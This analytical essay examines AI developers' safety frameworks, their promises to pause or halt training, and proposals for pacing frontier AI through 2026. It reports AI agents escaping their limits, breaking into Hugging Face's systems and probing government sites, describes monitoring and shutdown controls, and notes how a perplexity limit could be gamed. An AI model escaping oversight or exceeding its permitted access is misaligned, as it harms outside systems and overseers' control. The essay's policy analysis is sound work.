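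Removing the pause commitment was a revision of Anthropic's policy rather than a breach of it. No public evidence shows that Anthropic trained a model past a threshold without the required safeguards while the commitment was in force, and the breaches it admitted in 2024 concerned how it ran its tests. The revision was more orderly than Google's, because Anthropic had an amendment procedure, published its reasons and acted before the promise became hard to keep. It was also a reversal. In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop if its safeguards fell behind, and not to use other companies' recklessness as an excuse for continuing. It now gives the conduct of other companies as the main reason why it cannot make that promise. People who say that Anthropic went back on a promise are therefore right, in the ordinary sense of the words. Anthropic had warned that the policy would change, but the changes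 it told people to expect were new safety levels and better tests.

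## Rules for halting development at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training in February 2026, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still contained a rule for halting development. In August, OpenAI announced that Astra might have reached the level that triggers this rule. The company stopped some training that summer and more in September, only partly because of the rule.

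### OpenAI's rule in 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy, which included a model's ability to copy or improve itself. OpenAI would score every model as low, medium, high or critical in each area, both with and without safeguards. It could release a model only if the score with safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that score was high or lower.

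A project therefore did not have to end because its model scored critical without safeguards. OpenAI committed to having safeguards ready by the time a model reached that level that would lower its score to high, and it exempted work that made models safer. It described pausing as a "last resort" that it might need.

OpenAI also described a hypothetical case in which its staff discover a better way of prompting and forecast that a model still in training will reach "critical" cyber capability within six months. The chief executive accepts the forecast, and OpenAI stops training the model until it has safeguards that keep the risk at "high". Outside auditors then confirm that the safeguards do this.

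### The April 2025 revision

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced a sharper focus on the most important risks and stronger requirements for minimising them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars. It reaches Critical if it could create an unprecedented kind of threat.

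When a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI must secure it during development and have adequate safeguards before releasing it. At the Critical threshold, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of a Critical model in any of the three categories it now tracks until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

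This rule is blunter than the 2023 one and has no exemption for safety work. But OpenAI had not yet written a standard for Critical capabilities, and its appendix of sample safeguards covers only High capabilities. Read literally, the rule ends the halt once OpenAI has written the missing standard, though the company presumably has to meet it too, since it says elsewhere that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risks during development. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical capability. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post from the time, said that OpenAI had not worked out its response to Critical capabilities and that the document was not "much of a commitment".

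OpenAI also redefined Critical, which changed how soon the rule would apply.

| Area | Critical in 2023 | Critical in 2025 | Effect on the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in all software projects, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets | The first test now covers "many hardened real-world critical systems"; the second is unchanged | Can apply sooner |
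| Biology and chemistry | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, helps anyone create a known one, or does all the technical work itself | No longer includes helping anyone create a known threat | Can apply later |
| Autonomy | Survives and copies itself in the wild, steals its own weights, or does AI research fully autonomously | Is a superhuman AI researcher, or yields a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Can apply later, and no longer covers self-copying |
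| Persuasion | Can convince almost anyone to act against their own interests | Not in the framework | No longer applies |

OpenAI lowered the threshold for cybersecurity, the area in which it later had to use the rule, but raised it for autonomy. One of the two autonomy tests is met only after progress has continued at five times the 2024 rate for several months, by which time the acceleration the rule is supposed to prevent would be well under way. OpenAI calls this test a lagging indicator, though the other test could in principle give an earlier warning. The company moved self-copying to a list of risks for further research because it thought its account of the danger was not mature enough. It left out persuasion, which it said called for action across society and did not fit its definition of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported that this change made testing for disinformation voluntary.

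OpenAI also changed when it tests its models. In 2023 it promised to run tests before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubled. Its 2025 rules require tests before deployment, and during development only if OpenAI forecasts that the model could already pose a severe risk. This weakens the halting rule, because OpenAI can't use test results to stop a dangerous training run if it hasn't yet run the tests.

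A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff still makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate still decides. The chief executive's office appoints the group and can act without it, although the board can reverse the decision. Changes to the framework go through the same process, so the person who would have to order a halt can also approve a change to the rule. Anthropic's policy, by contrast, required its board to approve amendments.

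### The clause about competitors

The 2023 framework made no allowance for careless rivals. When OpenAI announced the revision, it wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune reported criticism of that line, and the actual clause is narrower than it sounds. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that a rival has developed or released such a system. It can then lower its safeguards in that area only if it:

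- judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledges the change;
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

The public acknowledgement is valuable because it would let outsiders see when OpenAI used the exception. The first condition is much weaker. Once a careless company has released a dangerous model, a second such model may add little to the danger and a third even less, so each developer can honestly conclude that its own lower standards make no meaningful difference. Keeping stronger safeguards than the rival is not much of a constraint either if the rival has almost none.

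OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using this clause. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning the risk from models that other companies have already released. OpenAI doesn't have to announce how much weight it gave this risk. It cited neither provision in its main posts about Astra.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

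Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, defined Critical Capability Levels at which a model could do severe harm without precautions. If a model was approaching one of these levels before the precautions were ready, the company would either pause further deployment or development or take other steps, such as more precise testing, to keep the model from crossing the level unprotected.

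In February 2025 Google DeepMind presented its security measures as recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. This exception is looser than OpenAI's because Google DeepMind did not promise to confirm what a rival had done or to keep stronger safeguards than the rival.

Google DeepMind (2025) revised its framework in September 2025. It sharpened the definitions of its critical levels, described a fuller risk assessment that ends with an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable, and said it applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas. Earlier safeguards tighten the rules if they work, and they make a halt less likely to be necessary, but Google still decides what risk is acceptable.

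Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, which covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, had a more explicit stopping rule, though with a high threshold. Meta would stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of the framework's catastrophic scenarios and Meta could not reduce the risk enough. If a model would give significant help but not uniquely enable a scenario, Meta would not release it but could continue developing it.

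The word "uniquely" in Meta's threshold has much the same effect as a clause about competitors. If people could already carry out the attack with a rival's model, Meta's model would not uniquely enable it and so would not meet the threshold. Meta would then not have to stop development or announce an exception.

### What OpenAI stopped in the summer of 2026

The Preparedness Framework was still OpenAI's main safety policy at the start of the summer. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a companion document explaining how its practices fit new laws in California and the EU, but it called the older framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

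During the summer, OpenAI's models repeatedly acted outside the limits set for them, and in July some broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI responded by pausing any research-cluster work in which frontier models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way of running code, then reviewed each type of work before letting it resume.

OpenAI also paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the pause followed the Hugging Face incident, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, gave the same explanation. OpenAI disclosed the pause on 18 August, after announcing its concerns about Astra. It described the two weeks in the past tense, so the pause must have begun by about 4 August, before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on the night of 6 August.

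The framework mainly affected Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI said it was pausing internal activities involving Astra that did not meet its new security controls. It also began monitoring all work in which Astra takes actions by itself. Training and tests that met the controls continued. On 18 August, "a significant number" of Astra workloads were still paused. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it trained at a smaller scale and gathered more evidence that its models would behave as intended.

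OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. In a post on 1 September, it designated Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level. It did so partly because Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release in the same post, although it initially restricted advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. Some smaller experimental runs remained on hold. OpenAI did not mention a halt to pretraining in any of these posts.

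OpenAI said the security work had come at "great cost" and delayed its frontier research, but did not say how much it spent. It estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Astra was late by "a certain number of weeks because everything was paused after Hugging Face". "Everything" is an exaggeration, since OpenAI says it continued a lot of work, but the delay to a major product was a real setback.

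### The second pause in September

OpenAI announced another pause on Friday 25 September, hours after disclosing that it was reviewing several more incidents. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to have to pause again. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that a new escape had occurred the previous weekend and that the security upgrades made after July had proved insufficient. OpenAI had restarted its largest run on the basis of its new requirements less than a month before this pause.

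On 23 October, OpenAI said that it had resumed training its most advanced models with tighter security and no internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that both RL training and internal use of the models had resumed. Training may have restarted much earlier, since Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) dated the restart to 1 October, after an 11-day suspension. Radar Digital is a minor outlet, but its dates fit Kahn's account because they put the start of the pause at about 20 September, the weekend of the escape.

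| What OpenAI stopped | Reason | Start | Resumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research work in which frontier models could run code or reach the internet | Hugging Face incident | July | Gradually, after separate reviews |
| RL training of the latest models intended for release | Hugging Face incident | By about 4 August | After two weeks |
| Astra work that did not meet the new controls | Possible Critical cyber capability | 7 August | Gradually; much of it still paused on 18 August |
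| Largest planned RL run | Need for better security and evidence of alignment | Before 18 August | 28 August |
| RL training and internal use of the most advanced models | Further incidents | About 20 September, announced on 25 September | 1 October, according to Radar Digital |

### Did the framework work?

OpenAI's treatment of Astra is the best evidence that a written threshold affected a company's behavior. OpenAI tested the model before release, published an unwelcome result within a day, and restricted its own engineers as well as its customers. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by OpenAI's framework, and possibly the first time a frontier company had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk. *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported that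 Boaz Barak, an OpenAI safety researcher, was proud that the company was "erring on the side of caution". Without a written threshold, OpenAI would have found it easier to treat the test results as good news about a product.

OpenAI never fully halted Astra's development. It can argue that it did not have to, because on 7 August it had only failed to rule out Critical capability, and by the time it confirmed the level it had already introduced stricter controls. That is a reasonable reading of the 2025 rule, but OpenAI devised those controls and judged them sufficient in under four weeks, with a valuable model waiting. It had also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that it was only starting to do so on 18 August. OpenAI had not promised to update the framework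 by then, so it broke no commitment, but it was less prepared than it had planned to be.

The framework did even less to prevent the Hugging Face incident. *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* (Muncaster, 2026) identified one of the models responsible as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High. The rule for halting development did not apply at that level, so a model could do serious damage without coming close to triggering it. OpenAI more or less conceded this in August when it said it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework.

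John Strand, who owns a security company, told Muncaster that AI developers had spent more than a year warning others about the need for safeguards but "didn't do it themselves". He wants outside oversight. Another executive, Nick Mo, objected that criminals already use freely available models with similar abilities, so restricting Astra mainly hampers legitimate customers. Mo's objection applies to limiting access after release, but not to securing the model during training, when the danger comes from what the model itself might do.

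OpenAI seems to have responded to the incidents before they became public. It says it restricted its research clusters immediately after the July incident, and if Radar Digital's dates are right, it stopped training in September about five days before telling anyone. However, Fortune (2026) reported in early September that evidence had emerged of another incident that OpenAI had failed to disclose. Outsiders therefore can't assume that they know about every incident, or that OpenAI paused after each one.

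Anthropic's behaviour also suggests that incidents mattered more than written rules. In August it said its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents. Six months earlier, Anthropic had removed its general promise to pause, yet it did much the same as a company that had retained one.

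OpenAI has since adopted rules triggered by what a model does, whatever its rating. Under its August monitoring system, staff are expected to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert about it is a false alarm. On 18 November, OpenAI published safeguards for research, internal use and public release (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). Training now takes place offline, and work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. For research work, OpenAI can also cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. These rules stop individual pieces of work, sometimes very briefly, and they apply even if the chief executive has not decided that a model is Critical.

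## Calls for a joint slowdown, from the 2023 open letter to 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some training in the second half of 2026 without waiting for anyone else, but only for weeks. When company leaders have talked about slowing down for longer, they have nearly always said their rivals must slow down too. Such a promise doesn't require a company to act until its rivals do, so if every company makes it, none of them has to slow down, even if they all sincerely want development to slow.

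### Why each company waits for the rest

Two developers who both think a joint slowdown would be best may still keep racing because neither is confident enough that the other will slow down. For example, each might score the outcomes as 4 if both slow down, 3 if it races while the other slows down, 2 if both race, and 1 if it slows down alone. If p is the probability that the other developer slows down, the average score is 4p + (1 − p) for slowing down and 3p + 2(1 − p) for racing. Slowing down has the higher average only when p is greater than one half.

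A joint slowdown is harder to achieve with more competitors. Suppose a company will slow down only if all four of its rivals do, and thinks each is 80% likely to do so, independently of the others. The chance that all four slow down is 0.8 to the fourth power, or about 41%, so the company keeps going even though it trusts each rival fairly well.

Game theorists call this an assurance game, and trustworthy information about the other players can solve it. The problem is worse if the developers prefer winning to slowing down together. If racing past a slower rival is worth 4 and slowing down together only 3, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which usually takes penalties to solve. A company with either set of preferences has reason to announce that it will slow down if others do, so outsiders learn little from the announcement.

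### OpenAI's charter and its 2023 statements

OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, published its charter in April 2018. It worried that the last stage of work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) would become a race with no time for precautions. It used the term to mean highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

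OpenAI's promise is an unusual way out of the waiting problem because it offered to yield to a leader without asking for anything in return. But OpenAI would decide whether the leader was close enough to AGI and had good enough values, and few companies are likely to conclude that their fiercest competitor deserves their help. There is no public sign that OpenAI has ever applied the clause to a rival. The commitment seems to have lapsed, although OpenAI could also say that no rival has yet met the condition. Not applying the clause isn't a breach, since the condition depends so heavily on OpenAI's own judgment.

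In February 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a vaguer suggestion in the essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He wrote that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced developers to agree to "limit the rate of growth of compute used for creating new models".

Three months later, Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and its then chief scientist Ilya Sutskever went further, suggesting that the leading developers could agree to cap how much frontier capabilities grew each year, backed by a new international organisation. They also wanted the public to set the bounds of such systems democratically, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*. Altman and Brockman returned to both ideas in November 2026.

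### The open letter of March 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. The institute quoted Altman's sentence about limiting compute and replied: "We agree. That point is now."

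The institute wanted a pause that outsiders could verify and that included "all key actors". If the companies could not arrange one quickly, it wanted governments to impose one. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outside auditors to check. The proposed pause was narrow enough that a company could comply while still selling GPT-4 and improving smaller models.

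More than 30,000 people eventually signed the open letter. They included the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and, from industry, Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Emad Mostaque of the image-generation company Stability AI, and several researchers at DeepMind. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign, so the list lacked most of the people with the authority to stop the relevant training runs. None of the three companies announced a pause.

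Altman responded at an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April. He agreed that developers needed more caution and rigour, but said the letter lacked technical detail about where to pause. He also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time, though he remained free to change those plans. If his statement was accurate, OpenAI could probably have promised a six-month pause on larger models with little disruption to its plans, and a public promise might have given its rivals some of the assurance they lacked.

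In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that a pause "made little sense back then". He writes that the question was always what anyone would do with the extra time. Models in 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, so in his view studying how to align them was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair objection to pausing for alignment research but a poor one to the rest of the letter, because companies could have written shared protocols and worked out how to verify a pause without dangerous models. More than three years after the letter, Amodei and other company leaders were asking the US government to help develop much the same tools.

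Musk's part in the letter attracted suspicion because he was about to become a competitor. He had registered a company, X.AI, in Nevada on 9 March, about two weeks before the letter appeared. When he introduced xAI publicly in July, he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but a pause did not seem realistic. xAI released its first Grok model in November.

None of this broke the letter's terms, because by xAI's own figures the first Grok was weaker than GPT-4, and the six months were over by the time it came out. But Musk had asked other companies to make a sacrifice that he did not have to make, and a newcomer gains from any pause among the leaders. He also went ahead for the usual reason, which was that others would not stop, so he might as well build AI himself.

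### How the idea returned in 2026

In January 2026, Amodei was still wary of the people who had called for drastic measures. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argued that when worry peaked in 2023 and 2024, "some of the least sensible voices rose to the top" and demanded extreme actions without enough evidence. That same month, he and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind discussed the pace of AI at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Hassabis said a somewhat slower pace would be good for society but would require coordination. Amodei said geopolitical adversaries made slowing down very hard. He added that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident they could work it out.

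Both men said they would like to go slower, and each named someone else as the obstacle. Neither proposed a test to show when that obstacle was gone.

In June the Anthropic Institute, a research group within Anthropic, published a post on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself with less and less human help. Anthropic has since proposed ways to track this process in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which reports how much of the company's research AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents' actions, and how it divides its computing power. Outsiders would need figures like these to tell whether a company had kept a promise to slow down.

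In July, employees of the frontier companies published a joint statement. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported signatures from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta staff, and the total later reached 1,171. Unlike the 2023 letter, the statement was signed by people who could stop a training run, including Amodei; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan; and Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao.

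*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked for much less, however. It called on the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It said that society "may need the option to buy time", and that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Signing it did not commit anyone to slowing down. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

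### Amodei's September essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but similarly misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

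Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did, but the other two required cooperation. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

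In the essay, Amodei hoped the plan would provide "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability. But he accepted that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. In November he said that lead was rarely more than 6 to 12 months. By his own figures, an agreement among American companies would probably gain less time than he wanted, and the rest would depend on China.

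In the essay, Amodei moved from wishing for a slower pace, as he had in January, to calling one necessary, and he linked the change to events since then. This was not quite a reversal, since he had never promised to race and still rejected a general pause.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) records how quickly other AI executives endorsed Amodei's essay. The essay appeared at 10 a.m. in Washington, and about an hour later Musk quoted it and wrote "Dario is right". At 12:30 p.m. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and at 7 p.m. Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

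Musk signed the 2023 letter, although Berkowitz writes that he had pointedly not joined earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. He had more to lose this time, because in 2023 he had no frontier model to hold back and now he headed SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. He had supported a pause, dismissed it as unrealistic while building a competitor, and then supported slowing down again. But his three-word social media post did not commit SpaceXAI to anything, and Berkowitz sensibly advises waiting to see whether the companies agree on what "slow" means.

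### What Anthropic did in November

Amodei announced the first concrete measures on 30 November. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

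Anthropic put off creating its next model by pausing pretraining, although Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, described it as holding off the model's release. It did so even though Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable". He was rejecting a halt to the whole field, and in the same passage he wrote that if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". That is the closest thing to a replacement for the pause promise that Anthropic removed in February, but he gave no test for when it would apply.

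Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He is right by that measure, since six weeks is half of a three-month lead. But it is less substantial compared with how much Anthropic has sped up. ABC News reported METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a company that lost six full weeks in a year would still make about as much progress as it would have made in 92 weeks at the previous year's pace. Anthropic lost less than six full weeks of work because it could still improve existing models through RL.

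Readers of the forum LessWrong argued over whether the delay was real. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a user called Archimedes wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Jacob Young replied that a fake delay would be egregious and that an insider would expose it. Roger Dearnaley pointed out that Anthropic had also moved a significant number of researchers from capabilities work to safety. Archimedes' question is the right one, because a delay means little without a credible original schedule. The evaluators working inside Anthropic may be able to answer it, and their account would be better evidence than the hope that a whistleblower would expose a fake.

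Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period. After training a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to improve the capabilities of later models, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Amodei presented this as a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

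The two-week wait matters more as development gets faster. If a company needed 26 weeks to develop each generation of models, the wait would lengthen the cycle by about 8%. If AI cut the cycle to four weeks, the wait would lengthen it by half. It would therefore slow a runaway acceleration reasonably well but have almost no effect on the present pace. Anthropic's older models can also continue the research during the wait. Amodei suggested a much longer wait for legislation, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. The difference between the two waits gives some idea of how far Anthropic is prepared to go alone.

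By early December, the companies had taken a few steps by themselves and proposed several that needed other people's agreement.

| Measure | Who | Status | Depends on others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with employee-like access | Anthropic | Begun | No |
| Pause in training the most capable models | OpenAI | September to October 2026 | No |
| Pretraining delay of at least six weeks | Anthropic | Under way until at least January | No |
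| 14-day wait before using new models in capabilities research | Anthropic | Adopted as an experiment | No |
| Common standards and limits on the rate of progress | Amodei | Proposed | Yes, other companies and governments |
| Mandatory testing and speed limits | Amodei | Proposed | Yes, legislators |
| Limits on superintelligence relative to people | Altman and Brockman | Proposed | Yes, other companies |

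Every measure put into practice had been unilateral, which weakens the claim that competition makes it impossible to slow down alone. A leading company can evidently withstand a delay of several weeks. No company has tried a six-month delay, so whether one could withstand that is unknown.

### The limits that Altman and Brockman proposed

Altman and Brockman published their own proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, later on 30 November. They argued for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather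 never build superintelligence" than let people lose control of their own future by building it.

They called this a commitment that "every frontier lab should be willing to make", but they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that crossed it. OpenAI argued that shared rules were necessary so that cautious companies did not fall behind. Landymore mocked Altman's worry that AI was moving too fast: "If only there was someone who could do something about it." This is a little unfair to OpenAI, which had paused training in September at what it called "a real competitive cost". It is a fairer criticism of the proposal, because OpenAI did not offer to observe any limit before others accepted it.

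OpenAI did suggest a measure for the limit, perplexity, which Pachocki had proposed the week before. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of −log(probability) for the tokens that actually came next, and perplexity is the exponential of that average. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. A limit would prohibit companies from training models to a perplexity below a certain value until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

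In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) thanked OpenAI for publishing its figures, which Pachocki admitted would give competitors a clearer picture of the company. Mowshowitz also quoted a METR employee who thought perplexity a much better basis for pacing than compute, because much of the recent acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently. A company could stay within a compute cap like the one Altman suggested in 2023 and still speed up.

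Such a limit might begin to matter quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. If those are natural logarithms, the annual fall in perplexity grew from about 2% to about 14%. But OpenAI measured perplexity on text from its own codebase, so other companies could not directly compare their results with OpenAI's.

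### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the idea, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss "an excellent research tool", but he thought it had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss measures only the raw pretrained model and misses whatever the model learns from RL.

In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning (RL). Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of RL, which has alignment problems of its own. Companies could also use the time to find better training methods to use once the limit rose.

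Kaplan's point about RL is especially awkward for OpenAI, because a perplexity limit would not have covered the RL runs it stopped in August and September. OpenAI stopped those runs because its models were behaving dangerously.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), researchers at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reached a more favourable verdict in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They agreed, however, that a company could cheat. For example, a model that never produced the letter Z would give zero probability to any token containing it. Since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, the model's measured perplexity would be infinite, however capable it was. Auditors would easily catch that trick, but they might miss a subtler one.

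Larsen and colleagues also worried that companies would store up improvements they discovered while the limit applied. Somebody might steal these improvements, or a company that abandoned the limit could use them all at once. They thought existing pretrained models might already be good enough for RL to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. They still supported the proposal if a reasonable third party judged compliance, because even a temporary limit would gain time and companies could improve it later. Their support seems right, provided the limit does not replace rules on RL. OpenAI and Anthropic agree on more than their exchange suggests. Both want shared measures and have published data they would normally keep secret, though neither has yet named a value that it will not cross.

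### Objections to the slowdown plans

Critics from opposite sides have accused the companies of seeking regulatory capture, meaning control over the rules that are supposed to constrain them. David Sacks, an investor and former Trump official, suspects that the leading companies want government rules to hold back competitors. Others fear that the companies will write weak rules to avoid stronger ones.

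Karpf (2026) makes the second argument in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. He believes Amodei is sincere but says that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that the company will revise them if they get in its way. He is particularly doubtful about the embedded evaluators. Supervisors work inside banks because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf argues that evaluators who work among Anthropic's staff for far lower pay will eventually apply for jobs there, and that they will not be independent if the industry pays them well. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose the fraud at the American energy company Enron. He would rather see existing regulators, such as the Federal Trade Commission, enforce the law more aggressively.

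Amodei's November plan addresses part of this. He called for "rigorous, mandatory testing" by government agencies or organisations they license, and for blocking the training or deployment of models whose safeguards are inadequate for their capabilities. Those rules would also bind Anthropic, and they would provide the public authority that Karpf found missing in September. They would probably still burden Anthropic less than a company that had not already adopted similar practices. That advantage gives legislators a reason to consult other people too, but it hardly justifies rejecting mandatory testing.

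Antitrust law is a more practical obstacle. It generally forbids competitors to make agreements that restrain trade, and a pact among the largest AI companies to improve their products more slowly could look like one. Amodei conceded that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. This risk gives companies a real reason to seek official backing before they agree on limits. It does not prevent a company from setting its own limit, and Kaplan understood Pachocki's suggestion as roughly that kind of individual step.

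The timing also drew criticism, because Anthropic was preparing to go public when Amodei wrote his September essay. Karpf concluded that Amodei's concern took "a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since he was not worried enough to delay the listing. Altman, by contrast, said in an interview released on the day of the September endorsements that OpenAI would not list its shares that year because it had too much safety work to do. Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised $81 billion. Eleven days later it announced the pretraining delay, and its shares rose 15.9%.

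The rise suggests that investors did not consider the delay very costly, but one day's trading is weak evidence about their reasons and doesn't show that the delay was a publicity exercise. The listing does make a long pause harder, because Anthropic now has public shareholders who may object to lost revenue, so the timing was poor if Amodei expected to need such a pause.

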